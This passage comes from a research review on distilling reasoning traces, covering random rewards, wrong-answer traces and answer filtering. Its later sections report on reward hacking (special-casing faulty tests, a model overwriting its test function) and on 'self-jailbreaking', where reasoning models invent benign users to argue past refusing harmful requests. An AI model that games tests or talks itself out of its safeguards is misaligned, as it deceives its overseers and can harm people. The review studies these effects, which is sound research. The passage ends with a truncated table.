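*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects clipping as the explanation for the gains from random rewards and attributes them to the model's initial strength. A model that is usually right writes few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared saved copies of OLMo2-7B from different points in its original training, using newly generated arithmetic problems that no model can have memorised. One copy came from the end of general pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding selected, more task-focused text. Both then trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. The earlier copy gained an average of 0.6 or 2.9 points, depending on which copy had written the responses, while the later one gained 4.5 or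 13.7. The difference must come from what the later copy had already learned, and neither memorisation nor initial accuracy can fully explain it.

With responses they wrote themselves, the copies showed a clear progression:

| Point in original training | Starting score | Mean gain, right answers rewarded | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (34 billion tokens) | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
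| End of general pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Start of task-focused stage | 13.5% | – | 26.8 |

The last figure is fragile because four of the eight runs produced most of it. Among twelve copies from the task-focused stage, only three gained more than 10 points on average from random rewards, and one lost 11.8. Still, Mao and colleagues found a similar order with supervised fine-tuning. Training on full solutions began to help earlier in the model's development, and training on solutions with masked numbers helped most later. A model seems to need the content of worked solutions less once it has nearly acquired the skill.

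### Invalid examples in prompts

Researchers had seen something similar in prompting before they began training on wrong traces. A few worked examples in a prompt often help a model reason, without any training. For *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), researchers rewrote the reasoning in all of those examples by hand so that it no longer led logically to the answer. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) reports that replacing valid reasoning with invalid reasoning had little effect in such work. The 2022 researchers had expected the model to gain little from the invalid examples, or even do worse than with no reasoning in the prompt. Evidently the examples mostly showed the model what kind of output to write.

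Havrilla and Iyer gave GPT-4 six examples of adding ten-digit numbers with a detailed written procedure of their own design. The model got 92% of new sums right with clean examples, but its accuracy fell steadily to zero as they randomly changed digits in more of the examples. They think the model had probably not seen this procedure before and had to learn it from the prompt. Errors in examples are harmless when the examples only point to a skill the model already has, but not when the model has to learn the skill from them.

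### What elicitation leaves unexplained

The maze and arithmetic students trained from scratch had no earlier skills, so they learned everything they could do from their training data. This shows that a student can learn new skills from traces. But the answers in their training data were correct, so these results don't show how much a student can learn from wrong answers.

Wrong-answer traces may not have taught the students of Chandra and colleagues anything new on Countdown, even though the students solved none of the puzzles beforehand with a bare prompt. A score near zero is poor evidence that a skill is missing. The OLMo2 copy that started at 2.5% gained almost 80 points from brief reinforcement learning, far too much for it to have learned arithmetic from nothing. Two other copies both started at 3.5%, but under the same training, which rewarded right answers, one never got above 8.5%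 and the other reached 55%.

The score with worked examples in the prompt is a better baseline, but it can still understate what a model already knows. In Yang and colleagues' tests, two examples in the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 40.5% to 35.4%, while fine-tuning on ten raised it a lot. The score after fine-tuning on one kind of solution can also understate what the model already knew. Llama scored 20 points higher on school word problems after training on wrong-answer traces than after training on human solutions, and that difference could be new skill or existing skill that the human solutions didn't bring out.

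A more direct comparison looks inside the models. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked how much of a trained reasoning model's ability they could reproduce by nudging the original model it was built from:

1. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds, according to the model's internal activity while writing them.
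2. For each kind, they searched for a direction in the original model's internal activity that made it write that kind of step.
3. The original model then solved problems. Where the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determined which kind of step to push for.

If the original model already had the skills and training only taught it when to use them, this hybrid should do almost as well as the reasoning model. It recovered about 76% of the gain on average for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but about 11% for four students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

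The contrast holds for models of the same size. With Qwen2.5-32B as the base model, the hybrid raised the MATH-500 score from 61% to 82% when the target was a model trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 96%. The hybrid reached only 66% when the target was a student of DeepSeek-R1 that scored 97.5%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use the skills it has, while imitation gives it new ones. They acknowledge that their search may have missed the right directions in the imitating students. The hybrid also recovered nothing for the two smallest of those students but 15% to 20% for the larger ones, which fits the idea that bigger models already know more of what the teacher does.

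The student probably does both, in proportions that depend on the model and the data. A few solutions in a familiar style can elicit skills a model already has. A large set of traces from a teacher that reasons differently is more likely to teach it something new. Elicitation alone cannot explain why Gemma-2-2B got worse after training on nonsense solutions, which had the usual layout and were as close to its own style as good solutions were.

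### Why scattered errors cost less than consistent ones

Even a student that learns something new from its traces can tolerate many wrong answers, provided the errors vary. For example, a trace might have 40 steps of 15 tokens each, or 600 tokens in total. In step 25 the teacher writes "7 × 8 = 54", and every later step correctly uses the 54. The final answer is wrong, so a filter that checks final answers would discard the whole trace.

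In 39 of the 40 steps, though, each line follows from the text before it. Those steps contain 585 tokens. In step 25, another 14 tokens set up a sensible multiplication, and only one token is wrong. That token adds more to the loss than an average token because the student gives it a low probability. If it adds 3.9, like the false subtraction in the Countdown trace, and the other tokens add 0.6 each, it accounts for about 1% of the total loss.

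What the student learns from that 1% depends on the other traces. For any token v that could come next, training pushes the student's score for v up or down in proportion to

q(v) − p(v)

where q(v) is how often v appears at that point in the training data and p(v) is the student's current probability for it. The push stops when the two are equal. Now suppose that "7 × 8 =" occurs 1,000 times in the training set.

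| Errors in the data | "56" | "54" | Other results | Student's most probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40, scattered | 975 | 3 | 22 | 56 |
| Half, spread evenly over ten results | 500 | 50 | 450 | 56 |
| Half, always "54" | 500 | 500 | 0 | A tie |
| 60%, always "54" | 400 | 600 | 0 | 54 |

Random errors lead to different wrong results, so the student doesn't learn any one of them strongly, even when half the data is wrong. A repeated error trains the student towards the same wrong result each time. It can also spread to new problems, because it follows a rule the student can learn, while random errors don't. For example, a teacher that always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column writes 52 − 37 = 25. A student can learn that rule and write 71 − 48 = 37, even if it has never seen that problem.

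The error in this illustration carries over into later steps, and Havrilla and Iyer found this kind of error more damaging in their experiments. But their students had trouble only when such errors were far more frequent than one in 40 steps. At one in 40, most traces in the set would still show a correct multiplication at any given point.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared the effects of random and consistent errors by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. The largest model, with 86 million parameters, solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors and 35.5%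 after training with the false rules.

That gap could come entirely from the splitting in the table above, so Krestnikov also added up the probability of every wrong solution that the error program could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution 50% of the total. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model gave it 59.0%, a modest preference for the correct solution that smaller models didn't show. With false rules, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, which shows no preference for it. Larger models, with up to three billion parameters, showed the same pattern. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, a model favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons.

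The one exception was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution sound. The models somewhat favored the correct version over this rule. Something besides consistency therefore matters, and Krestnikov leaves open what it is. These models also saw a correct solution to every problem, unlike students trained on wrong-answer traces.

The same difference appears when the error is in the reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a faulty checker that accepted wrong answers if they contained a trigger, such as the word "python". When the trigger always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the model no longer exploited the fault. Presumably the model could then earn more reward by answering correctly, since right answers were always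 rewarded.

### What the two explanations predict about conduct

All these experiments measured accuracy, so any conclusion about dispositions, such as a tendency to cheat on tests or give harmful advice, is an inference. A disposition recurs across tasks, so it is more like a false rule than an isolated mistake.

If students learn procedures from traces, they should pick up what a teacher does consistently, and pick up more of it as they see more traces. If a teacher routinely says it has checked its work when it hasn't, the student would learn to do the same, but it would mostly not learn an occasional lapse. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) makes the related argument that when feedback is flawed, models easily learn simple bad habits that reliably lower the loss, such as flattery.

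If traces mainly bring out behaviour the student had already encountered in its original training, a handful might be enough to do so, possibly in situations the traces never mention. The same traces could then greatly change one model's behaviour and leave another's unchanged, as random rewards did with Qwen and Llama. One could test this by training several base models on the same traces, varying the number from ten to many thousands, and measuring behaviour as well as accuracy. Under either explanation, the number of wrong final answers in a training set would be a poor predictor of which dispositions a student takes from it.

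## Should traces be filtered by their final answer?

Once a teacher model has attempted a set of problems, developers usually choose between keeping all the traces and keeping only those with correct final answers. Filtering gives cleaner data, but there is less of it, and it covers a different mix of problems.

### What the filter removes

The teacher attempts each problem several times. A program then compares each attempt's final answer with the reference answer or, for code, runs the solution on a set of tests, and discards every attempt that fails.

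Filtering by final answer can remove good traces along with wrong ones. An attempt that hits the length limit before stating an answer fails, however good it was up to that point. A correct answer in an unexpected format can also fail, which may account for part of the "wrong" set in Tian and colleagues' mathematics experiment. The largest side effect comes from giving every problem the same number of attempts.

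For example, the teacher might make four attempts at each of 1,000 easy problems and 1,000 hard ones. It solves the easy problems 90% of the time, using 2,000 tokens per attempt, and the hard ones 10% of the time, using 12,000 tokens per attempt.

| | Easy | Hard | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces before filtering | 4,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| Traces after filtering | 3,600 | 400 | 10% |
| Problems with at least one trace left | 1,000 | 344 | 26% |
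| Tokens before filtering | 8.0 million | 48.0 million | 86% |
| Tokens after filtering | 7.2 million | 4.8 million | 40% |

Filtering removes about 656 of the hard problems completely, because the chance that all four attempts at one fail is 0.9⁴, or 66%. It also removes most of the text about hard problems. Cutting the unfiltered set to 4,000 traces would match the filtered set's size, but about 2,000 of those traces would still be of hard problems, compared with 400 in the filtered set. A comparison matched for size therefore still mixes the effect of correct answers with the effect of easier problems.

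Real datasets show the same shift. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined MetaMathQA, a popular collection of filtered solutions written by GPT-3.5. The collection had no new solution for 51.1% of the hardest problems in the MATH training set. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original set but accounted for only 10.5% of the solutions.

Their remedy keeps the filter and gives hard problems more attempts. In one version, the teacher keeps trying each problem until it has 40 right answers or reaches a cap on attempts. In the other, the target rises with the share of attempts that fail, up to 192 right answers for the hardest problems. The teacher, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, solved 90% of a sample of test problems at least once in a little over 100 attempts. Students trained on about 590,000 traces from either version did better than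 students trained on the same number of ordinarily filtered traces. Every trace in this comparison had a right answer, so the improvement must come from the different mix of problems and solutions.

Extra attempts take more compute now than they did for Tong and colleagues, who capped solutions at 2,048 tokens and could generate 35,000 in about an hour on one GPU. A modern reasoning trace can be ten times as long. In the illustration, collecting 3,600 correct traces for the hard problems would take about 36,000 attempts instead of 4,000.

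### What the filter lets through

Lucky answers also make up a larger share of the traces kept for hard problems. Suppose that 2% of the attempts in each group of the illustration reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which makes 80 lucky traces per group. They are about 2% of the 3,600 traces kept for easy problems but 20% of the 400 kept for hard ones. If the teacher can't solve a problem at all, every right answer it gives is lucky, and more attempts only add more lucky traces. Chandra and colleagues also found traces with right answers and flawed reasoning in a small hand check.

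*OpenMathInstruct-1* (2024), a collection of 1.8 million filtered solutions, gives an example of a right answer reached through flawed reasoning and notes that simple filters have trouble catching such cases. In another example, the model had a reference solution in its prompt and copied the ages of some children from it instead of working them out. Developers can write rules against particular faults, but only faults that someone has already noticed. *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions* (2022) removed duplicates and limited the number of lines in a solution to keep training from encouraging the model to pad its work with trivial steps.

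For code, the filter's reliability depends on the tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that when generated tests were added to 257 programming problems, some solutions that had counted as correct failed on 134 of them. Some of these solutions were faulty, but some problems allow several valid outputs, and a strict comparison rejects those that differ from the expected one. The project therefore dropped any problem where the new tests rejected more than a quarter of the supposedly correct solutions, or where at least 5% of the wrong ones still passed.

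Checking only that code runs is a much worse substitute. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), a model wrote and ran code while solving competition mathematics problems. About a third of its right responses contained code that failed to run, and 36% of its wrong responses contained only code that ran, so filtering by execution would have discarded many right responses and kept many wrong ones.

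### What happened when developers skipped the filter

*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest apparent benefits of keeping traces with wrong answers. The method is meant to make a reasoning model write less. The model first wrote a trace for each of 1,000 hard problems. The researchers then gave a related model, which doesn't reason at length, more and more of each trace until it could solve the problem. Each training example kept only as much of the trace as the related model had needed, which was none for about a third of the problems.

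Of the 1,000 traces, 421 had correct final answers. The table compares training on all 1,000 with training on just those 421, using two 30-problem competitions as tests.

| Training traces | AIME25 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original reasoning model) | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 1,000 | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| 421 with right answers | 43.3% | 33.3% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that models learn useful reasoning from traces with wrong answers, and that the reasoning in a trace can matter more than its final answer. They point out that filtering mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems. The standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens in the full set and 8,300 in the filtered one.

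The experiment can't establish this, because the filtered set was also less than half the size. The scores are unreliable too, because the gap is two problems on AIME25 and six on HMMT25, and every score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, as if the model had attempted each problem once. The paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, give the unfiltered method 59.4% on AIME25 and 32.7% on HMMT25, apparently for the same model. That HMMT25 score is slightly below the filtered set's score in the table. On AIME25, training on either set lowered the model's score, so the comparison there is about which set lowered it less.

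*OpenCodeReasoning* offers a better test because it compares training sets of equal size. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) built this NVIDIA dataset by having DeepSeek-R1 solve competition programming problems, and checked each solution with up to 50 generated tests. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on all the solutions, on those that passed every test, and on an equal number that failed. Scores are percentages of new problems solved, averaged over 64 runs for LiveCodeBench and 16 for CodeContests.

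| Training solutions | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Correct | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Incorrect | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

Training on the incorrect solutions produced scores five points higher on LiveCodeBench, and the averaging makes chance an unlikely explanation. But Ahmad and colleagues found that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems, as in the illustration above. This probably explains much of the gap. Their largest gains came from adding more varied and difficult problems, so they kept incorrect solutions in the final collection. Even the "unfiltered" set excluded programs with invalid syntax.

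Chandra and colleagues mostly drew their right and wrong traces from the same problems, and the right-answer traces did better in nine of thirteen comparisons. The two results are compatible because a right trace can be better than a wrong trace for the same problem, while a wrong trace for a hard problem is more useful than another right trace for an easy one.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project that builds open training data for reasoning models, tested answer filters in mathematics, code and science. For each subject, the team generated 63,200 DeepSeek-R1 traces, applied each filter, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the remaining traces. The baseline was trained on a random half of the traces. The table shows each model's percentage score on tests in the subject it was trained on.

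| Traces used | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 65.6 | 27.4 | 51.9 |
| Random half | 64.8 | 25.1 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini judged the answer right | 61.4 | 25.5 | 46.4 |
| Answer agreed with the majority | 62.3 | 26.6 | 47.1 |

Both filters lowered mathematics and science scores by about two to three points compared with the random half. In code, the majority filter raised scores by 1.5 points. These differences are up to about three times the typical uncertainty, so they aren't all noise, but none of the filters clearly beat keeping everything. Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final recipe, although they had used it in an earlier release. The new dataset had 1.2 million traces, and the student trained on it was the best model of its size with open training data at the time.

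But neither filter used reference answers. GPT-4o-mini is a much weaker model than DeepSeek-R1, so it probably rejected many correct solutions to hard problems and accepted some wrong ones that looked plausible. A majority vote keeps any mistake the teacher makes consistently, which is the kind a student learns most easily. The experiment is therefore good evidence only against filtering with an unreliable judge.

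The choice of questions made more difference than filtering the answers. When the researchers picked the mathematics questions to which another model wrote the longest responses, the student scored 66.0% in mathematics, compared with 56.6% when they chose questions at random. Answer filtering tends to shift the data toward questions with shorter responses.

The smaller s1 dataset also selects for difficulty. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced 59,000 questions to 1,000, dropping any that either of two Qwen models could solve. Only 53.6% of the final traces had correct answers, compared with 63.0% in a follow-up version that used a different teacher. They kept the wrong ones to capture the process of reasoning. Training on the 1,000 traces raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. A small dataset in which about half the answers are wrong can therefore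 produce a strong student, but Muennighoff and colleagues didn't train a student on only the correct traces, so the result doesn't show that the wrong ones helped.

Some later evidence favours checking final answers. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, report that low-quality solutions broadly harmed performance outside the training subject, while verified long traces brought consistent gains. But low-quality solutions aren't always wrong, since a terse or badly explained solution can still end in the right answer. Another option is to filter by structure. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* reports that removing the most frequently branching traces helped student models.

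### Training against wrong answers

All of these students imitated the traces they were given, including the mistakes. Other methods use failed traces as examples of what to avoid, so their success is not evidence that imitating failed traces works.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, propose a method called REDI. It begins with ordinary fine-tuning on 78,000 right-answer traces. The second stage uses 53,000 pairs, each with a right trace y₊ and a wrong trace y₋ for the same problem x, and lowers this loss:

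L(θ) = − log p(y₊ | x) / |y₊| + α · log p(y₋ | x) / |y₋|

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a trace, and α sets how strongly training lowers the wrong trace's probability. The wrong trace has no effect when α = 0 and counts as much as the other trace when α = 1.

Suppose both traces are 600 tokens long and begin with the same 100 tokens. The right trace pushes the probability of each shared token up, and the wrong trace pushes it down. These pushes cancel when α = 1, but a fifth of the upward push remains when α = 0.8. After the traces diverge, training raises the probability of the right continuation and lowers that of the wrong one, including any sound steps in it, because the loss doesn't indicate where the mistake is.

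This makes the method unstable. The second term can keep falling as the wrong trace becomes less likely, and training can suppress similar right traces too. With α = 1 and a high learning rate, the student reached about 81% on MATH-500 and then collapsed, as both right and wrong traces became very unlikely. With α = 0.8 and the same learning rate, it learned just as fast and didn't collapse.

Xu and colleagues built their final model from a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had trained on right-answer traces for five passes, by which point its progress had levelled off. The second stage raised its average on five tests from 45.8% to 49.5%. They did not compare their method with plain imitation of the same wrong traces, so it's unclear which use of those traces would have helped more.

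An unreliable answer check does more harm in REDI than in ordinary filtering, because a filter only discards a correct trace that was marked wrong, while REDI trains the student not to produce it. The project counted a trace as wrong unless two automatic checkers both accepted it, so some of the "wrong" traces were probably right.

Training against failures is an older idea. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data* (2024), Setlur and colleagues reported that using wrong answers this way could help as much as having eight times the training data, provided the method estimated how much each step had helped or hurt.

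*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) uses a method called TrajFusion, which places one or more failed attempts at a problem before a successful one, with a short remark between them that prompts the model to reconsider. The student still imitates the failed attempts, but each training example ends with a correct solution. Problems with more varied errors get more failed attempts. TrajFusion and REDI both need at least one correct trace per problem, so neither can use the hard problems that the teacher never solved.

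### Checkers and single steps

Developers can also use failed traces to train a checker, a separate model that estimates whether a solution is right. The training data must include both correct and incorrect solutions, or the checker could score perfectly by approving everything. Developers can then use the checker to choose among several attempts, or to filter new traces that have no reference answer.

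*AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024) trains such a model, which it calls a value model, on right and wrong solutions that contain code. It leaves the wrong ones mostly unprocessed so that the model trains on many kinds of error. Among the right ones, it gives priority to solutions whose stated answer matches the output of their code, then to those in which all the code is correct, and then to the rest. This catches some solutions that reach the right answer by luck, which a comparison with the reference answer would miss.

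Grading each step would, in principle, solve both problems with the answer filter. In the 40-step trace from the previous section, where the false product comes in step 25, a step filter could keep the first 24 steps, or keep the whole trace but leave the false product out of the loss. It could also reject a trace that reaches the right answer only because two errors cancel.

Step grading is difficult in practice. Human labels are expensive, and He and colleagues found that even strong models miss many errors in long traces. A grader also needs to distinguish mistakes that are later corrected from mistakes that later steps rely on. Removing every false step would remove the failed attempts and their corrections too, and students trained on bare worked solutions did poorly in Li and colleagues' experiments. OpenThoughts, OpenCodeReasoning and s1 did not test step grading, so there is little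 evidence on whether it would improve large sets of long reasoning traces.

### When filtering pays

Whether filtering helps depends mostly on the type of task. It looks most useful when an answer depends on one fact or has to be exact, because a wrong trace then contains less that is worth copying. Training on right-answer traces roughly doubled scores on Countdown, and training on wrong answers severely hurt performance in Kabra and colleagues' reading comprehension experiment.

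Tian and colleagues' MMLU experiment is another case where most of the wrong-answer traces seemed to be actually wrong. The table shows the students' average percentage scores on general questions, the kind they had trained on.

| Student | Right answers | Wrong answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 52.1 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 | 62.2 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.2 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
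| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 50.0 | 52.2 | 53.6 |

Training only on traces with right answers beat training on the mixture by 2.4 and 4.0 points for the two largest student models. Smaller students gained little from this filtering or did worse. In competition mathematics and programming, filtering helps much less and removes more of the useful text.

The amount of data matters too. In *Z1* (2025), a student model trained on 107,000 traces with code scored 53.1 on average, compared with 50.1 when trained on a random 64,000 of them and 48.5 on a random 16,000. A filter that discards two thirds of the traces has to raise the average quality of the rest enough to make up for such a loss. Filters for length and difficulty also discard data. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on reasoning about images and text, found that both kinds of filter lowered scores, and it kept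 all 583,000 of its traces. Filtering does the least harm when the developer can generate replacements, especially for hard problems.

Finally, the check has to be reliable. Filtering has a good chance of helping when a program can compare each answer exactly with a reference or run a thorough set of tests. With an unreliable judge, the developer loses data without removing many of the errors. Even a perfect answer check would be a weak safety measure, since it ignores everything except the answer.

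A sensible compromise would be to filter within each problem instead of across the whole dataset. The developer would keep traces with correct answers where they exist, give unsolved problems more attempts, and keep a coherent failed trace for each problem that remains unsolved. In the illustration, this would preserve all 1,000 hard problems instead of 344. To test this approach, researchers could train one student model on the mixture and another on the same number of traces, all with correct answers. They could train a third on the mixture without the unsolved problems, adding other traces to keep the set the same size. Comparing it with the first would show whether the failed traces helped.

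## Can traces with right answers teach a model to cheat or to drop its safeguards?

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) describes an experiment in which a student model cheated more after training, even though every dishonest solution had been removed from the training data.

### Honest code from a prompt that encouraged cheating

The experiment used short programming problems that each came with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A model can pass such a test only by special-casing, which means writing code that returns the wrong value for that input. Azarbal and colleagues counted this as a hack. It is a simple form of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring).

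They made the training data in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote traces and solutions under a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The prompt told it to pass the tests even if that took special-casing, or it wouldn't be rewarded. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten attempts per problem and kept one that another model judged free of hacks. Azarbal then searched the set by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.
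3. They deleted the system prompt and trained GPT-4o-mini on the problems and the honest solutions.

As a control, another copy trained on honest solutions with the system prompt kept, and it hacked less than before. The copy trained without the prompt hacked significantly more than before on new problems of exactly the same kind, nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the prompt kept.

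A reader of the post objected to that last comparison because a model that sees an instruction to hack in every example may learn only to follow the instruction. The fairer comparison deletes the prompt in both cases. In that comparison, training on hacks produced more hacking than training on honest solutions, but training on honest solutions still increased hacking.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Afterwards, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot before the training, hacked less. In every model, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

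### How an honest example can teach cheating

The training examples come from the model's distribution p(y | h, x), where x is the problem, h is the encouraging prompt, and y is the trace with its solution, with the hacks filtered out. If h is kept during training, the model would have written most of this text anyway, and the main change is that the hacks are missing. If h is removed, training pulls p(y | x) towards text that the model would normally write only when told to pass the tests.

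In the trace for the smallest-number problem, for example, the model notes that the expected result is wrong and considers "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", then writes the correct function. A check of the code finds no problem, but the loss covers every token, so the student is also trained on the reasoning about the workaround. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that developers may need to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes.

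This mechanism can also account for the models that improved. Suppose that a model hacks only after its trace has considered gaming the tests. Then

P(hack) = P(considers it) × P(hacks, having considered it)

Training on honest solutions to such problems can raise the first factor while lowering the second. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Considers gaming the tests | Hacks if it does | Hacks overall |
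|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely hacks, before training | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Rarely hacks, after training | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Often hacks, before training | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Often hacks, after training | 60% | 50% | 30% |

A model that seldom thought about the tests may learn a lot from the traces, mostly bad habits, while one that already thought about them constantly may mainly learn restraint. Readers of the post proposed similar explanations, but the experiment didn't measure the two factors separately.

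### How suspicious were the traces?

The post printed several traces that openly discussed the faulty tests, and a reader asked for a random sample. The reader wrote that the result would be only slightly surprising if all the traces looked like that. Azarbal drew ten and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. A model then classified the whole training set, labeling 50% of the traces as mentioning a test case, 32% as stating an intention to pass the tests, and 20% as identifying a test as incorrect.

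The reader thought that was a lot, which seems fair. A developer who read the traces could have found much of what the student learned from. But programmers normally intend their code to pass tests. The trace that Azarbal called borderline counts the digits of a sum and includes a remark that the solution should pass all the given tests, which any conscientious programmer might write. A filter strict enough to remove such remarks would also remove a good deal of ordinary work.

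The same reader gave an 80% chance that removing the traces that state an intention to pass tests would at least halve the effect on other models. Azarbal expected that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the others. The figure is lower for GPT-4o-mini because a model may also pick up something from its own text that no reader can see. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports such a case, where filtered traces still passed on a preference for destructive actions. Hidden signals can't fully explain the effect here, because the traces also affected models other than the one that wrote them.

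Training a student on the code without the traces would test the mechanism more directly. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable, but the post doesn't include it. The evidence is also narrow. It comes from 146 examples of one programming task, plus a multiple-choice version of that task.

Azarbal and colleagues say their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. The usual explanation is that training rewarded the cheating. In *Steering RL Training*, for instance, Qwen3-4B could earn its reward by overwriting the function that tested its code, and it learned to do this in every run within about 100 steps.

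Removing hacks from the data can also work well. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed every hacking trace from a fine-tuning set before starting reinforcement learning, and hacking stayed near zero throughout. The two results are compatible if what matters is how much the remaining traces dwell on cheating, though neither experiment varied this.

There is better evidence that the prompt matters. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, did the opposite and added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. Students then learned less of that behaviour in all four settings tested. What a student learns from a trace seems to depend partly on whether the prompt already accounts for the behaviour. Deleting a prompt after generating text with it is a standard way to make its effect permanent, so a developer could accidentally do this with a prompt that stresses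 high scores.

### Harmless training and harmful requests

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with crimes and other serious harm. Training on ordinary mathematics traces may weaken this safeguard, although nothing in the traces encourages cheating. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested whether open models trained to reason about mathematics, science or code still refuse such requests. They used 313 harmful requests and had GPT-5 score each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe).

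The original models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while their reasoning versions did so for between 60% and 95%. One of these reasoning versions, s1.1-7B, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 traces about science, mathematics and puzzles, and it gave unsafe answers 80.2% of the time.

The models often argued themselves out of refusing. In its trace, a model would recognise that a request was harmful, then suppose that the user might be a security professional, a student or a novelist, although nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, after the "jailbreaks" users write to try to get around a model's safeguards. It occurred in 20% to 60% of the unsafe responses, depending on the model. The models could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking traces, they correctly described the request as harmful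 or illegal, and when asked directly, they classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

The students didn't copy these excuses from their teachers. Yong and Bach searched the training data of s1.1 for common phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" and found none of them. The student may have learned a more general habit of assuming that every problem has an answer and looking for another approach when one is blocked. That habit is useful in mathematics, but it could plausibly produce excuses when the obstacle is a safeguard. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't trace the excuses to particular training examples.

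Some evidence suggests that the excuses affect what the model does. Yong and Bach found two directions in the internal activity of s1.1's original model, one corresponding to compliance with a request and the other to its perceived harmfulness. In 102 traces they labelled by hand, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. When they regenerated the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, both scores barely moved. Strengthening the harmfulness signal after an excuse restored many refusals.

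The headline rates need careful interpretation, though. Any score above 1 counted as unsafe, including a 2, which, under the judge's instructions, means vague guidance or a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. The researchers also fixed the length of each trace at 500 tokens, much shorter than these models usually write. The list includes models trained only by reinforcement learning, so imitation isn't the only way to get this result.

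The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of right answers. Muennighoff and colleagues reported that about 37% of the training traces in s1.1, the follow-up to their s1 dataset, end in a wrong answer. Yong and Bach didn't train separate students on traces with right and wrong answers.

To remedy this, Yong and Bach added to the 1,000 traces about 50 that reason through safety policies, and retrained the model from the start. Unsafe answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on the mathematics and science tests. In a similar Llama model, they fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. The retrained Qwen model still failed 14% to 20% of the time against requests designed to get around safeguards. About 37% of its safe responses contained an excuse that it didn't act on, so the added traces reduced unsafe answers much more than they reduced the habit of making excuses.

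### A smaller and less regular effect

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained eight open models on three mathematics sets and found no rise in the share of harmful answers close to a jump from 5% to 80%. They counted an answer as harmful only if it scored at least 3 out of 5. The table shows the change in the share of harmful answers after training, in percentage points. MATH401 contains calculations without written reasoning, and the other sets contain worked solutions. For the last two columns, GPT-4o-mini rewrote longer GSM8K traces to remove or add certain reasoning patterns.

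| Model | MATH401 | MATH500 | GSM8K | Patterns removed | Patterns added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
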